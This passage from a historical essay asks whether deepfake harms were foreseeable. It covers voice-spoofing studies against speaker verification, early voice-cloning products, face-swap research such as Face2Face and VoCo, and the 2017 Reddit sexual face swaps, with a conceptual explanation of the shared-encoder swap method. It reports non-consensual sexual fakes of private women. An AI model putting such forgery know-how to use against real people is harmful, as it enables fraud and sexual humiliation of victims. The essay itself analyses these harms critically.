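Arkin also reported that Pentagon planners had discussed such fakes after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. They considered making a computer-generated video of Saddam Hussein crying or "in some sexually compromising situation" and distributing it widely in Iraq and the Arab world. Participants said the plan ended because of disputes over jurisdiction, doubts about the technology and the worries of Arab allies. They were speaking nine years later, so their accounts are weak evidence of what anyone foresaw in 1990.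 By 1999, however, washingtonpost.com readers had learned of a proposed sexual fake of a real person, a possibility that none of the scientists in Cook's article mentioned three years later. The intended victim was a dictator, and Arkin did not suggest that the same thing might happen to a private woman.

Some of the article now reads like a false alarm. Planners also discussed projecting an image of Allah in the sky over Iraq, and Arkin wrote of a secret hologram program that began in 1994. No such projection is known to have been used on a battlefield. The military did not take up Papcun's software either, although the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Technology to spoof human voices has been around for over fifteen years* adds that Hollywood was interested. The military had the clearest motive to use voice copying and the most money, and it had considered the technology and decided against it,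 which was a reason in 1999 to expect misuse to come slowly.

### Attacks on speaker verification

Engineers judge a speaker-verification system by how often it rejects the real customer and how often it accepts an impostor. In most tests, the impostor was another person talking normally.

Pellom and Hansen (1999), in *An experimental study of speaker verification sensitivity to computer voice-altered imposters*, tested a speaker verification system that rejected nearly all ordinary impostors. When they used a computer to make the impostors' speech resemble the customers', the system accepted most of it. The same year, Takashi Masuko and colleagues in Japan got a similar result with wholly synthetic speech, after training their synthesiser on a small sample from each customer. The synthesiser and the verifier used the same type of statistical model, and King describes this similarity as the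 origin of the field's concern.

Both groups worked with laboratory recordings, whereas a thief would have had to collect the customer's speech and send the imitation over a telephone line. Their warnings were still unusually useful, because the researchers identified an attack, showed how to carry it out, measured how often it succeeded, and could build both the attack and the defence.

Verification research helps explain why speech researchers published such warnings when graphics researchers did not. Pellom and Hansen presented their study at the same annual signal-processing conference where Kain and Macon had presented their mapping a year earlier. In the verification field, a successful forgery raised an error rate that researchers already reported, so a warning was also a publishable result. A researcher who wanted to show in 1997 that Video Rewrite could deceive someone had no such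 measure.

But researchers in the field studied whether false voices could deceive machines, and nobody had the job of measuring how often an accounts clerk or a grandmother would believe one. The results also did not become widely known. MIT Technology Review's *The Voice of Osama bin Laden* reports that by early 2004 Chase Manhattan Bank, Charles Schwab and Prudential Securities were using voices to control access to records and secure areas. *Voice Authentication Trips Up the Experts* (*The New York Times*, 2003) quotes experts who worry about telephone lines, microphones and voices that change with age and mood, but it does not mention synthetic speech. About fifteen years after the experiments, a writer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) still thought it unclear how easily someone could fool a voiceprint system. The ACLU of Massachusetts answered him with Arkin's article,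 though the 1999 studies had measured how easily it could be done.

Regular testing began in 2015 with ASVspoof, a series of public challenges in which research teams compete to tell genuine speech from artificial speech. Its organisers include Junichi Yamagishi, whose own work is on synthetic voices. In the first challenge, unit selection was the hardest attack for most detectors because it joins fragments of real speech. The 2017 challenge covered recordings of the customer played back to the verification system. The organisers did not add a separate task for deepfakes that involve no verification system until 2021, two years after thieves used a synthetic voice on a company in Britain. The fifth challenge, in 2024, used recordings of about 2,000 speakers in ordinary surroundings and included attacks tuned to defeat detectors.

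Other security researchers had begun to test people as well as machines. R&D World's *Automated Voice Imitation fools Humans and Machines* (2015) describes an experiment that found both vulnerable to an off-the-shelf voice-morphing tool.

### Natural Voices, 2001

On 31 July 2001 AT&T began selling Natural Voices, a unit-selection program from its own laboratory. According to The New York Times' *Software Is Called Capable of Copying Any Human Voice* (2001), the company said it could bring back the voices of dead celebrities. Lawrence Rabiner, a vice president of AT&T Labs, wanted to hear the late baseball announcer Harry Caray in Wrigley Field again. The article also used the phrase "the specter of voice cloning". King thinks the term probably originated in a paper published eleven years later.

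AT&T's voice software was more modest than its announcement. HITB's *AT&T Releases 'Realistic' Voice Software* (2001) reports that it cost $5,000 and offered a choice of three stock voices, Rich, Mike and Crystal, which still paused in the wrong places. A customer who wanted a particular person's voice had to send that person to a studio to read for 10 to 40 hours. A manager at IBM, which was developing a rival system, said the known methods needed a lot more work.

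The New York Times asked whether people might eventually get fraudulent calls that seemed to come from someone they knew. Scientists said that the technology was not yet good enough for fraud, and the newspaper suggested that the long studio sessions might calm fears for the time being. That was less reassuring than it seemed, because AT&T needed those hours of recording to make a product that customers would pay for, and a thief on a poor telephone line would not have needed a voice that good. Campbell's team had made a recognisable imitation of Alan Alda's voice from 20 minutes of recording, and AT&T's Bell Labs had licensed their system.

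James Fruchterman, whose charity tested the program for blind users, said that voices would soon deserve as little trust as photographs. Rabiner's answer to the question of who owns a celebrity's voice was a new contract clause, much as Poggio later proposed licensing the faces of dead film stars. One of the actors who had supplied a stock voice felt "a lot of dread" about the future of live actors. Like the speech researchers at AT&T, he was thinking about the market for voices.

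Outsiders thought of more misuses. In *Text to Speech Software Copies Any Human Voice*, a Slashdot discussion started by the user mindpixel, one reader imagined a politician's faked confession to a murder. Another, a former soldier, doubted that a general's voice would get anyone past a guard post. He recalled that soldiers had kept a senior officer he recognised out of his radio room until the colonel came, because the officer's name was not on the access list. Others typed in test sentences and found the program little better than older ones.

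Three months later Robin Springer, a lawyer and speech-recognition consultant, chaired a conference panel in New York. She recalls in Speech Technology's *Deepfakes Will Remain a Real Concern* that her most pressing questions were about voices nobody could tell from the real person's. She wrote this 23 years later and does not report the panellists' answers, so her account adds little to the evidence from 2001.

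Specialists were less reassuring by 2003. Jan van Santen, a speech researcher in Oregon, said that methods for copying voices were readily available and that fakes were getting harder to detect. Schroeter, who had led the Natural Voices team, wrote the next year that listeners sometimes could not be sure whether they were hearing a recording or a synthesiser. His essay covers applications and technical limits at length but does not cover forgery.

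In January 2004 a columnist at *Technology Review*, the magazine that had carried Amato's warning, tried to work out how someone could have faked a new tape of Osama bin Laden. He considered an impressionist, spliced recordings and a son who sounded like his father, and settled on the son. He believed bin Laden was already dead, though American forces did not kill him until 2011. He knew a good deal about voice identification, but he did not include voice conversion or synthesis among the possibilities. He may have thought these methods too crude, but more likely he had not heard of them.

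### Thieves on the telephone

At least one journalist foresaw the fraud that took money from companies twenty years later. Flood, writing about Chatr soon after it became known, probably in the late 1990s, listed its possible uses as jokes at the expense of famous people, calls to radio stations from Elvis and "voice fraud, a potentially rich new area for criminal enterprise". He imagined an obliging employee asking "Mr Trump" whether he needed anything else after the money had gone to an account in Miami. This is close to the engineer's imaginary warning of 1995, but Flood gave no date. He also noted that Chatr needed an hour of the victim's speech and that listeners could still tell it was a machine.

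The warning that callers might impersonate relatives came later, in September 2007. David Howard, a professor at the University of York, told a science festival that he expected to be able to synthesise "anybody's voice saying anything" within 10 to 15 years, or between 2017 and 2022. The Irish Times' *Tech advance sparks prospect of 'vocal terrorism'* reports his fear that callers would pretend to be relatives or a bank manager, or that someone would broadcast false information in a political leader's voice. Turton (2007) adds that the false bank manager could ask for account details and empty the account. Howard wanted a public debate about such research to begin at once. The first well-known voice fraud came in 2019.

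Howard predicted the date correctly but was wrong about the method. He expected convincing voices to come from modelling the shape of the vocal tract, and had so far managed only vowels. Schroeter had already written that this approach produced natural vowels but mediocre consonants, and that scientists lacked the knowledge to go further. The convincing voices came from neural networks trained on many speakers' recordings. Someone who judged Howard's forecast in 2007 by its technical basis would have had good reason to reject it.

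Others raised concerns after Howard. At a computer-ethics conference in 2008, Kimppa discussed a synthesiser under development at the University of Turku in *Right to Ones Voice?* and called misuse "possible, if not even probable". He argued that its design should limit abuse, and he raised the idea of a watermark. In 2017 the security expert Bruce Schneier asked readers of *Forging Voice* to imagine a phone call in the voice of "someone the victim knows".

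| Warning | Which harm | Who to whom | Route | When | How likely or large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, late 1990s | Theft by false orders: right | Criminals, to whoever handles a rich man's money: right | Copying a voice from recordings: right | Not given | "Potentially rich" |
| Arkin, 1999 | False statements and compromising video of leaders: right | Armed forces, to an enemy leader: right | Voice morphing and faked video: right | "Not too distant future": too early | Not given |
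| Pellom and Hansen; Masuko and colleagues, 1999 | A machine accepts a false voice: right | Impostors, to customers: right | Altered or synthetic speech: right | Already possible in a laboratory: right | Most attempts succeed: measured |
| The New York Times, 2001 | False calls from people one knows: right | Culprit not given, to anyone: partly right | Synthetic voice: right | "Eventually": too vague | Not given |
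| Van Santen, 2003 | Fakes that are hard to detect: too vague | Not given | Voice copying: right | Already under way: partly right | Not given |
| Howard, 2007 | Phone fraud and false broadcasts: right | Callers posing as relatives or bank managers: right | Model of the vocal tract: wrong | 2017 to 2022: right | "Possible" |

Flood and The New York Times had named phone fraud in general terms by 2001, and Howard later did so independently. Judged by whether several writers named the same harm and roughly the same victims, voice fraud was more foreseeable than sexual deepfakes. It was also easier to imagine, because people already committed fraud by telephone and a copied voice only made that fraud more effective.

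The missing dates mattered less here than they did for the senators of 1996, because companies had an easy defence. They could require staff to call back on a known number before sending a large payment, which takes a few minutes and also stops ordinary impostors. By Hand's formula, that precaution was worth taking even if voice copying never improved. The soldiers in the radio room had followed a similar rule, which required no knowledge of speech synthesis.

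## From laboratory demonstrations to misuse, 2004 to 2018

While the scientists whom reporters questioned in 2002 worked on mouths, other researchers were learning to move whole faces from one picture to another. Two early papers on face swapping don't mention misuse. The sexual face swaps that spread in late 2017 came from a hobbyist using free software. Nothing suggests that he used any of the research programs that had alarmed journalists over the previous two years.

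### Automatic face replacement, 2004 and 2008

A retoucher could once paste a face into another photograph only if both pictures showed it from the same side and in the same light. Blanz, Scherbaum and colleagues (2004), in *Exchanging Faces in Images*, got around this with a 3D model based on laser scans of 200 heads. The model describes any face as an average plus a weighted sum of typical variations:

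S = s̄ + Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ and T = t̄ + Σᵢ βᵢtᵢ

S is the shape of the face and T its colouring. Each sum has 149 terms, so 298 weights describe a face. Another 22 numbers describe the scene, including the angle of the head, the camera and the light. The user clicks on about seven points of the face, and the program first estimates all these numbers. It draws the resulting face, compares the drawing with the photograph pixel by pixel, and adjusts the numbers until the two nearly match. It also penalises unusual values, to avoid a deformed head that happens to fit. This took four and a half minutes on a computer of the time.

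The program then draws the face from one photograph using the scene numbers from the other, so that its angle and lighting match the other photograph. The user marks any hair that falls over the old face, and the program puts it back over the new one.

Blanz and colleagues proposed that customers could use the program to try on a hairstyle from a magazine, and that it could improve face recognition by first turning every face to the front. In a 2002 test, doing so raised the best verification rate from about 55% to 85%. They also put volunteers' faces into a film poster and the painting *American Gothic*. The closest they came to discussing harm was a joke in the acknowledgements, where they thanked the people who had left their portraits "to the mercy of our manipulative experiments". They planned to move on to video.

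Four years later, Bitouk, Kumar and colleagues (2008) at Columbia University removed the need for clicking as well. *Face Swapping* used a library of about 33,000 faces, which their software had collected from websites such as Flickr, instead of a 3D model. For each face in a photograph, the program searches the library for faces with a similar angle, sharpness, skin colour and lighting. It adjusts the best candidates, blends them in, and keeps the one whose edges fit best. This takes about a second.

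Their main purpose was privacy. Google Street View showed many people "who have not consented to be photographed", and replacing their faces with strangers' faces would look better than blurring them. The same method could also produce a group portrait in which everyone is smiling. The press accepted that the method's purpose was privacy. Slashdot's *Face-Swapping Software To Protect Privacy* (2008) added witnesses, police officers and soldiers to those the software might protect.

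Bitouk and colleagues tested the results on 12 people, who saw 50 pictures for up to five seconds each. The viewers failed to mark 58% of the swapped faces as fake, compared with 75% of the real ones. (An answer of "not sure" counted as "real", which raises both figures.)

The program was a poor tool for harassment because its good results depended on choosing a convenient face from thousands, while a harasser wants one particular face. Bitouk and colleagues wrote that it suited uses in which the user does not specify the new face. Still, their concern for consent could have led them to anticipate the later misuse. They considered passers-by in the street, but did not discuss whether the 33,000 people in the library had agreed to have their faces put on strangers' bodies. A reviewer could have raised that question in 2008 without knowing anything about neural networks.

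### Face2Face

*Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2016) changed the expression of a person in a video in real time, while keeping their identity. In the demonstration, a man with a goatee pulls faces at a webcam, and George W. Bush makes the same faces in an old CNN clip.

The program uses a descendant of the 3D model from 2004, for which Blanz and Vetter supplied face data. It adds expressions:

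face shape = average + E_id·α + E_exp·δ

The 80 numbers in α describe the permanent shape of someone's face, the 76 in δ describe the current expression, and another 80 describe colouring. According to the copy of the paper that Thies and colleagues posted online in 2020, the program first establishes the shape of the person's face from a few frames of the target film, which takes about 20 seconds. It then tracks the expressions in both films by the method Blanz and colleagues had used, drawing a face and correcting it until it matches the picture.

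The program measures how each small patch of the actor's face has stretched or turned compared with his resting face, then looks for the δ that would change the patches of the target's face in the most similar way. It does this instead of copying the actor's 76 numbers because people have different resting faces and smile differently. Finding δ is a least-squares problem, and most of the calculation is the same for every frame, so the program can do that part in advance.

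Face2Face takes the inside of the mouth from the target's own footage, because its 3D model doesn't reproduce teeth and tongue well. It looks for a frame in which the mouth is close to the right shape and warps it to fit. Bregler's group had done something similar with footage of Kennedy in 1997, but their program could not work live. Face2Face produced about 28 frames a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card.

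Thies and colleagues aimed to make it "virtually impossible to notice the manipulations". Their method worked on almost any YouTube clip in which the target moved his mouth enough, though beards, long hair and hard shadows still caused problems. The clips they listed show Obama, Trump and Putin, as well as two film actors and a singing teacher. They proposed using the method for virtual reality, video conferences and dubbing.

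### VoCo and *Synthesizing Obama*

Later in 2016 Zeyu Jin, a Princeton graduate student who worked with Adobe's researchers, demonstrated VoCo at an Adobe conference. The event's host was the comedian Jordan Peele, who later voiced the fake Obama of 2018. Jin played a clip of the comedian Keegan-Michael Key saying he had kissed his dogs and his wife, in that order. Jin changed the order by editing a transcript. He then typed in "Jordan", and Key's voice said he had kissed Jordan. When Jin added "three times", Key's voice said that too. Radiolab's radio programme *Breaking News* (2019) includes a recording of the event.

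*Technology edits voices like text* (Emery, 2017) describes how VoCo produces a newly typed word. A standard robotic voice first reads the sentence to provide the timing and melody. Unit selection then follows this reading to build the word from snippets of the real speaker's recordings. VoCo therefore combined unit selection with voice conversion, the two methods of the late 1990s. It needed 20 minutes of speech, or 40 for the best results, and listeners mistook its automatic edits for real recordings more than 60% of the time. Durin Gleaves, an Adobe product manager, wanted to help film editors when an actor had said "shoe" but the object was a boot.

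In *Synthesizing Obama*, Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017) trained a recurrent neural network on many hours of Barack Obama's weekly video addresses. This kind of network processes a sequence step by step and keeps some memory of earlier steps. Theirs learned which mouth shapes went with which sounds. Given a new soundtrack, the program predicts the shape of the mouth at each moment, paints a detailed mouth in that shape, turns it to match the head in an existing video and pastes it in.

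The group mostly took Obama's own words from one occasion and put them into film of another. But one demonstration used an impressionist's voice, so Obama's lips formed words he had never spoken. Like the Kennedy clips, this was a small-scale example of the misuse, made with no intent to deceive.

These programs also differed in how much material they needed, which affects who is at risk. A network that needs many hours of a person speaking to camera threatens presidents and newsreaders. Face2Face needed one suitable clip, but in 2016 many private people had published only photographs of themselves.

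### What the researchers said about misuse

In May 2016 the press office of Thies's university in Erlangen (FAU) asked him about misuse in an interview titled *Researchers present facial manipulation software*. "Of course the risk of image manipulation is high," he answered, but he added that people had long been able to edit photographs and video well. He hoped the work would make the public more aware, and said a doctoral student in his department would study how to expose fake videos.

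Thies and colleagues made the same argument in a note beside the Face2Face video. They called the video "purely research-focused" and said they wanted to present the technology in an "approachable and fun way". Film studios, they wrote, had used computer-made images for over 30 years, often without viewers noticing. They mentioned their work on detection and ended the note with a smiley, but did not say what someone might do with the program or who might be targeted.

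According to the note, Face2Face was new because it could alter recorded video in real time on an ordinary PC. Forgery itself was old, but the comparison with Hollywood left out this change, which mattered most for misuse.

Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman was less prepared for the question when Radiolab's reporter Simon Adler asked her. The programme's page is dated 2019, but the interviews appear to be from 2017, before the Reddit videos. She worked on moving faces because she wanted to see her mother, who lived in Israel, as a hologram on her couch. She said that scientists invent and show the technology, and then everyone has to think about the next steps. She also said that people who knew such videos existed would be more sceptical. Adler objected that a man had recently taken a gun to a pizzeria because of a ridiculous written story. She replied that she was a computer scientist and "not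 worried too much", because the technology was reversible, by which she probably meant that software could detect it.

Her colleague Steven Seitz hoped to be in a room with Einstein or Carl Sagan. According to Hopwood's *Manipulating the evidence with deepfake technology*, the first author, Supasorn Suwajanakorn, wanted Richard Feynman to lecture to children in any language. Suwajanakorn later worked on a browser plug-in that flags fakes. Jin's supervisor at Princeton, Adam Finkelstein, expected VoCo to start the same debate about sound that Photoshop had started about news photographs. He pointed out that an editor could already reverse a speaker's meaning by cutting out the word "not", but that VoCo made such changes easier.

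The longest statement came in 2018 from a group that included Thies and several others from Face2Face. By then the researchers had a new tool, the generative adversarial network, which Fortune (2019) credits Ian Goodfellow with inventing in 2014, when he was a doctoral student in Montreal. One neural network, the generator, makes pictures, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Each learns from the other's successes, and the designers aim for a balance in which the discriminator is right only half the time, as if it were guessing.

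In *Deep Video Portraits*, Kim, Garrido and colleagues (2018) trained such a system to turn a plain computer drawing of someone's head into realistic film of that person. An actor could then control the person's head movements, gaze and blinking as well as their expression. On the project's web page, the researchers wrote that they and others in the field have a duty to discuss "the potential misuse of a new technology". Their one example was a video altered "in a way which is disrespectful to the person" in it. They did not mention the Reddit videos, which had by then been in the news for months.

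They argued that telling real from fake is easier than making a fake, so "it will always be possible to train a highly accurate detector" for any specific method of forgery. They had trained such detectors for their own videos. They added that companies could watermark every edited film and that no creative user would object.

The words "specific method" limit this claim, because a detector trained on one program's output may fail on another's, and forgers don't announce which program they used. Kim and colleagues are also inconsistent on the page about how good the forgeries were. They report in the summary of the paper that viewers found the edits "hard to detect", but say in the statement that visible flaws made most forgeries "easy to spot". Watermarks had the same weakness as when Ezzat proposed them in 2002, which is that forgers don't have to use them.

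Farid, who examined pictures for news agencies, thought it would always be easier to make a fake than to find one. He told Radiolab that he could probably catch 75% of the best counterfeiters' fakes, but he needed half a day or a day for each picture, and editors sometimes gave him 20 minutes. He and Kim's group may both have been right, since a detector can work well in a laboratory even if nobody has time to check what is spreading online.

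### The Reddit face swaps

According to Anderson, somebody opened a Reddit forum called "deepfakes" on 2 November 2017, and it soon had several thousand visitors. It took its name from a user who posted pornographic videos with the faces of actresses such as Gal Gadot. Samantha Cole reported on him on 11 December in Motherboard, Vice magazine's technology site (Cole, 2017, copied in *Use of accessible, open-source AI to create fake pornography raises concerns*). He would not give his name, but told her that he was not a professional researcher, just a programmer interested in machine learning.

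In a 2018 essay for Vice, Cole recalls that she first found him in a forum for pornography with celebrity look-alikes. His videos were popular in a group whose members edited actresses' faces onto still pictures of porn performers, much as other hobbyists had done in the 1990s. He extended the hobby from still pictures to video.

| Part of the face swap | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The idea of putting an actress's face on a performer's body | Hobby forums |
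| The method of training the network | Academic research; he compared his to a program by Nvidia researchers |
| The programming tools, TensorFlow and Keras | Free, open software |
| Pictures of the face | Google image search, stock photographs, YouTube |
| Film of the body | Existing pornographic videos |
| Computing power | A consumer graphics card, within hours |
| Testing, advice and a simple app | Members of the Reddit forum |

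Academic research did contribute, but not the research on faces. Nothing he told Cole refers to the work of Blanz, Bitouk or Thies. The Nvidia program he mentioned could turn film of a summer scene into a winter one, and its makers declined to comment on this use of the idea. TensorFlow was a general machine learning tool that Google gave away to anyone.

### One encoder and two decoders

His method, as it became known through the forum's software, uses a type of network called an autoencoder. It has two halves. An encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns the list back into a picture. To swap two people, the program trains one encoder E on pictures of both of them, but gives each person a separate decoder, D_A and D_B. It distorts every picture slightly and trains the networks to restore the original. In symbols, it tries to make this total as small as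 possible:

Σ |D_A(E(w(a))) − a| + Σ |D_B(E(w(b))) − b|

Here a and b stand for pictures of the two people, and w is the distortion. The total is small when each decoder can redraw its own person from the encoder's list. During training, A's decoder never works on a picture of B.

To swap the faces after training, the program runs a frame of B through the shared encoder and gives the resulting list of numbers to A's decoder instead of B's. The output, D_A(E(b)), is A's face with B's expression, at B's angle.

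This works because the list is too short to hold a whole face. The same encoder compresses pictures of both people, so it does best if it uses the same numbers for things that vary in both sets, such as head angle, light and whether the mouth is open. It doesn't need to record that A has a narrow nose, because A's decoder draws only A and can learn the nose once. A frame of B smiling and looking left becomes a list that means roughly "smiling, looking left", and A's decoder draws A doing that. With two separate encoders the swap would fail, since the third number might stand for a smile in A's list and a turn of the head in B's.

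The maker told Cole that he could produce millions of distorted pictures for training from a few hundred originals. If he then put in someone else's face, he said, the network "will think it's just another distorted image" and try to turn it into the face it was trained on. His early videos had visible faults, such as a box that sometimes appeared around Gadot's face.

The network learns what it needs from the pictures, so nobody has to click on points, scan heads or label sounds. This made much of the expert knowledge in the earlier programs unnecessary. The basic method also does not need Goodfellow's competing networks. Fortune called them the technology behind most deepfakes, but the maker described no second network that judged the results. A warning about adversarial networks or live reenactment, the famous techniques of the time, would not have covered the technique that people first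 misused widely.

### From one programmer to anyone

In mid-January 2018, FakeApp appeared on the forum, letting people who could not write code use the method. The Next Web's *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit* (2018) reports that one user built it. Cole's essay describes how members posted their failed attempts, with blurred and twisted faces, so that others could learn from them, and helped beginners with every problem.

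Within weeks, users also began to share fakes of private citizens, including their high school girlfriends, according to another article in Vice. Cole spoke to a minor YouTube celebrity who learned from her viewers, many of middle-school age, that someone had made a fake of her. Reddit banned such material on 7 February 2018, fourteen weeks after the forum opened, but the trade continued elsewhere. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) found men who ordered fakes of co-workers, classmates and friends, usually for about $20. One customer supplied 491 photographs of a woman's face, many of them from her Facebook account.

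Cole had asked the maker in December whether he had thought about consent and blackmail. He answered that "every technology can be used with bad motivations" and that nobody could stop that. He added that film-makers had used similar technology to recreate the actor Paul Walker after his death. Thies's group had also cited Hollywood, and Ezzat's group had compared its program to a water pump. Since a dubbing laboratory and a maker of sexual fakes gave the same defence, it isn't evidence that either considered the risk carefully.

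### Could withholding code have mattered?

Hagendorff (2019) notes in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* that many research groups in this field, including the one behind Face2Face, did not release their code. He treats openness as a scale that runs from an idea, through pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, a trained model and source code, to a finished product. On this scale, Thies and colleagues went as far as a detailed paper on Face2Face. It gave their equations, the settings and the computer they used, but a reader would still have had to write the program.

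This made no difference to the Reddit swaps, because their maker didn't need the Face2Face code, which changed a person's expressions but kept their identity. Keeping the idea of face swapping secret wouldn't have helped either, because the forum's members had been swapping faces by hand for years. To stop the maker, someone would have had to withhold autoencoders, research on image translation or TensorFlow, all of which have many harmless uses. Hagendorff thinks restricting basic research is misguided and would consider limits only on narrow applications such as synthetic media.

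There is better evidence that access to a finished tool matters. The method was public on the forum before FakeApp appeared, but according to Cole, it was only after its release that every fake porn enthusiast seemed to be making videos. If Thies's group had released an easy program in 2016, live reenactment might have spread in the same way.

Radiolab's reporters unintentionally tested the effect of withholding a tool. Adler wanted to fake a conversation between Bush and Obama and hinted to Gleaves that he would like to try VoCo. Gleaves said that Adobe had not shared it with anybody and that he didn't have a copy himself. Adler turned to a speech company in Edinburgh, which had built a Bush voice from about six hours of presidential addresses, but the hosts found the result terrible. Two graduate students in California then tried to animate the faces, but gave up because the clip had too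 many side views and the wrong lighting. Only a simpler video of Obama alone, with a few words changed, turned out well enough to frighten the Radiolab team. Withholding VoCo slowed the forgers and lowered the quality of their work, but with expert help they still succeeded.

Hagendorff gives two answers to the usual objection that someone else will build the tool anyway. One group's restraint may influence others to hold back, and someone else's success is only likely to some degree, not certain.

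Some invented figures illustrate how strong these answers are. If ten other groups each have a 20% chance of building and releasing the same program within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A group that holds back therefore has an 11% chance of delaying the release by a year. If its example persuades five of the ten to hold back too, the chance of a delay rises to 0.8⁵, or 33%, so its influence on other groups matters more than its own decision. But a forum is much harder to restrain than a research field. If a thousand members each have only a 1% chance of writing an app, somebody will almost certainly write one.

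A delay also helps little unless someone uses it. Legislators, websites and police had from 2004 to 2017 to prepare for face swaps, yet Reddit banned them only after the forum had become famous. Withholding code could have helped if researchers had also warned the people who write such rules, but their warnings were too vague for that. Adobe's decision not to sell VoCo had a limited effect because another company offered a similar service. Hagendorff reports that by 2019 Lyrebird offered voice copying on its website, though customers could copy only their own voices. That restriction probably prevented more fraud than Adobe's decision did, as long as customers could not go to a less careful supplier.

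Kim and colleagues would object that research on fakes is also how people learn to detect them. That is a good reason to study forgery but a weaker reason to publish everything, because a laboratory can share its program only with forensic researchers.

### Why the statements were about politics and film

The first widespread misuse of these programs was sexual, but the people who made them talked about dubbing, video calls and the public's trust in video, partly because of the material they worked with. Matthew Aylett of the Edinburgh company told Radiolab that the weekly presidential address was ideal because it was plentiful and free of copyright. Researchers therefore demonstrated their programs on presidents, which drew viewers' attention to presidents as well.

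The interviewers' questions also mattered, and none were about sex. Adler asked Kemelmacher-Shlizerman about fake news when Americans were arguing about it and the 2016 election. Film was the other obvious subject because film-makers were the expected customers, and the researchers also drew on film in their reassurances.

Fear of political fakes, including their effect on elections, was reasonable in itself. Hopwood describes a 2010 experiment in which the psychologist Steven Frenda and the magazine Slate showed over 5,000 readers doctored news photographs. One showed Obama shaking hands with Iran's president. Half of the participants said they remembered the events, and 27% remembered seeing them on the news. Conservatives were more likely to remember the handshake, while liberals were more likely to remember a fake picture of Bush on holiday during Hurricane Katrina.

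That can't be the whole explanation, because the emphasis on politics continued after sexual fakes were discovered. Seven weeks after Cole's report, Engadget (2018) presented the Reddit videos mainly as a coming "fake news threat". NPR (2018) discussed manipulated presidents in its report on them. In October 2018, Nießner and Thies described in *EU Commission* (2018) how they had shown Face2Face at a Brussels conference on protecting the coming European elections. Cole complained in her essay that the news media had rushed "straight past sex and consent". For a newspaper, a fake video of a president launching missiles is a bigger story than one that humiliates an actress. Researchers may also find it easier to discuss democracy than pornography in public.

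People outside the laboratories had thought of the other harm. HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Face2Face* collects remarks from a discussion site popular with programmers. One reader imagined "the next generation of cyber bullying" in high schools. Alice breaks up with Bob, who uses her YouTube videos to copy her face and voice, then posts a fake video in which she lists everything sexual she misses about him. The comment is undated, but it appears below one from October 2017 on a page that seems to put the newest first, so it was probably written before the first Reddit swaps became known.

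| Warning | Which harm | Who to whom | Route | When | How likely or large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thies, 2016 | "Image manipulation": too vague | Not given | Video editing: right | Already possible: right | "High" |
| Nick Bilton, journalist, on Radiolab, 2017 | False recordings of politicians: right | Culprit not given, to politicians: partly right | Face and voice software together: right | Next few years: right | Nobody will know what is real: too strong |
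| Jon Klein, former head of CNN in the US, on Radiolab, 2017 | Fake videos among teenagers: right | 14- and 15-year-olds, to each other: right | The same software: partly right | "Tomorrow": too vague | Not given |
| Hacker News reader, probably 2017 | Sexual humiliation: right | Boy, to former girlfriend: right | Face and voice copied from her own videos: partly right | "Next generation": too vague | "Really easily" |

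The anonymous reader needed no special knowledge to name the harm and the victim more accurately than any of the researchers did. The reader got the technique partly wrong, describing Bob making Alice talk, whereas the Reddit users put women into existing sex scenes. This error would hardly have mattered to a school or a legislator.

By then such abuse had already happened. Around 2013 Noelle Martin, a young Australian who was not famous, searched for a picture of herself on Google and found pornographic fakes with her face. Fortune (2023) calls them deepfakes, but nobody had the Reddit method yet, so whoever made them must have used other means, probably ordinary editing software. Martin never found out who it was, but she suspects that the person used photographs from her social media page. Anyone working on face synthesis after 2013 could have learned from a case like hers who the victims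 would be and where the pictures would come from. The people who asked Thies and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman about misuse could have learned this too, if they had looked for existing victims.

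## Predictions made after 2017, checked against harms up to 2026

Once the Reddit videos were in the news, forecasters knew what the technique was and who its first victims were. Between 2018 and 2020, lawyers, security analysts and members of Congress published many predictions about deepfakes, some with a date for when they would come true. Together, the predictions covered most of the harms that later became common. But the most prominent warnings were about elections, where there has so far been little demonstrable damage.

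### Two surveys of misuse, 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covers only technologies that already existed, at least as laboratory demonstrations, or were plausible within five years, so its forecasts ran to February 2023. Its 26 contributors came from universities, campaign groups and companies such as OpenAI. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, ten months before Cole's first article on the Reddit videos.

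*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argued that when a program does work that used to take a skilled person, more people can carry out attacks, more often and against more victims. Its examples for synthetic media were impersonation by speech synthesis, which it classed as a threat to digital security, and manipulated video, which it classed as a threat to political security. Both later happened. Thieves used a synthetic voice to defraud a company in Britain in 2019, and a fake video of Zelenskyy calling for surrender appeared in 2022. The report's summary does not mention sexual images, although face-swapped pornography on Reddit had been in the news for two months. Nudify apps fit the report's argument better than either of its examples, since a schoolboy can now do in a minute what once took a hobbyist an evening with editing software.

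Chesney and Citron (2018) named far more harms in *Deep Fakes*, which they posted as a draft in July 2018 and published in the *California Law Review* the next year. They expected the tools to spread despite any efforts to guard them, because somebody would turn the research into easy-to-use software and post it online. Governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons because plutonium is scarce, they argued, but making a deepfake takes only knowledge and data.

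Their list of harms began with those to individuals. Blackmailers would use fakes to threaten people who had done nothing wrong. Criminals who falsely claimed to have kidnapped someone would collect more ransoms if they could play the victim's voice. Fakes would show people endorsing products. They also predicted sexual fakes, expected most victims to be female, and quoted forum users as evidence. One user wanted to make a video of his ex-girlfriend, and another had faked a girl from his high school using around 380 photographs from her Instagram and Facebook accounts.

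*Deep Fakes* then sketched eleven short scenarios of harm to society. In one, a false audio clip appears to reveal a candidate's crimes on the eve of an election. In another, emergency officials seem to announce a missile strike on Los Angeles, much like the false news bulletin that Goodell had imagined in the 1980s. The paper's strongest claim was that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later" in elections, which no election can disprove because the prediction has no date.

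### A bet for a cocktail

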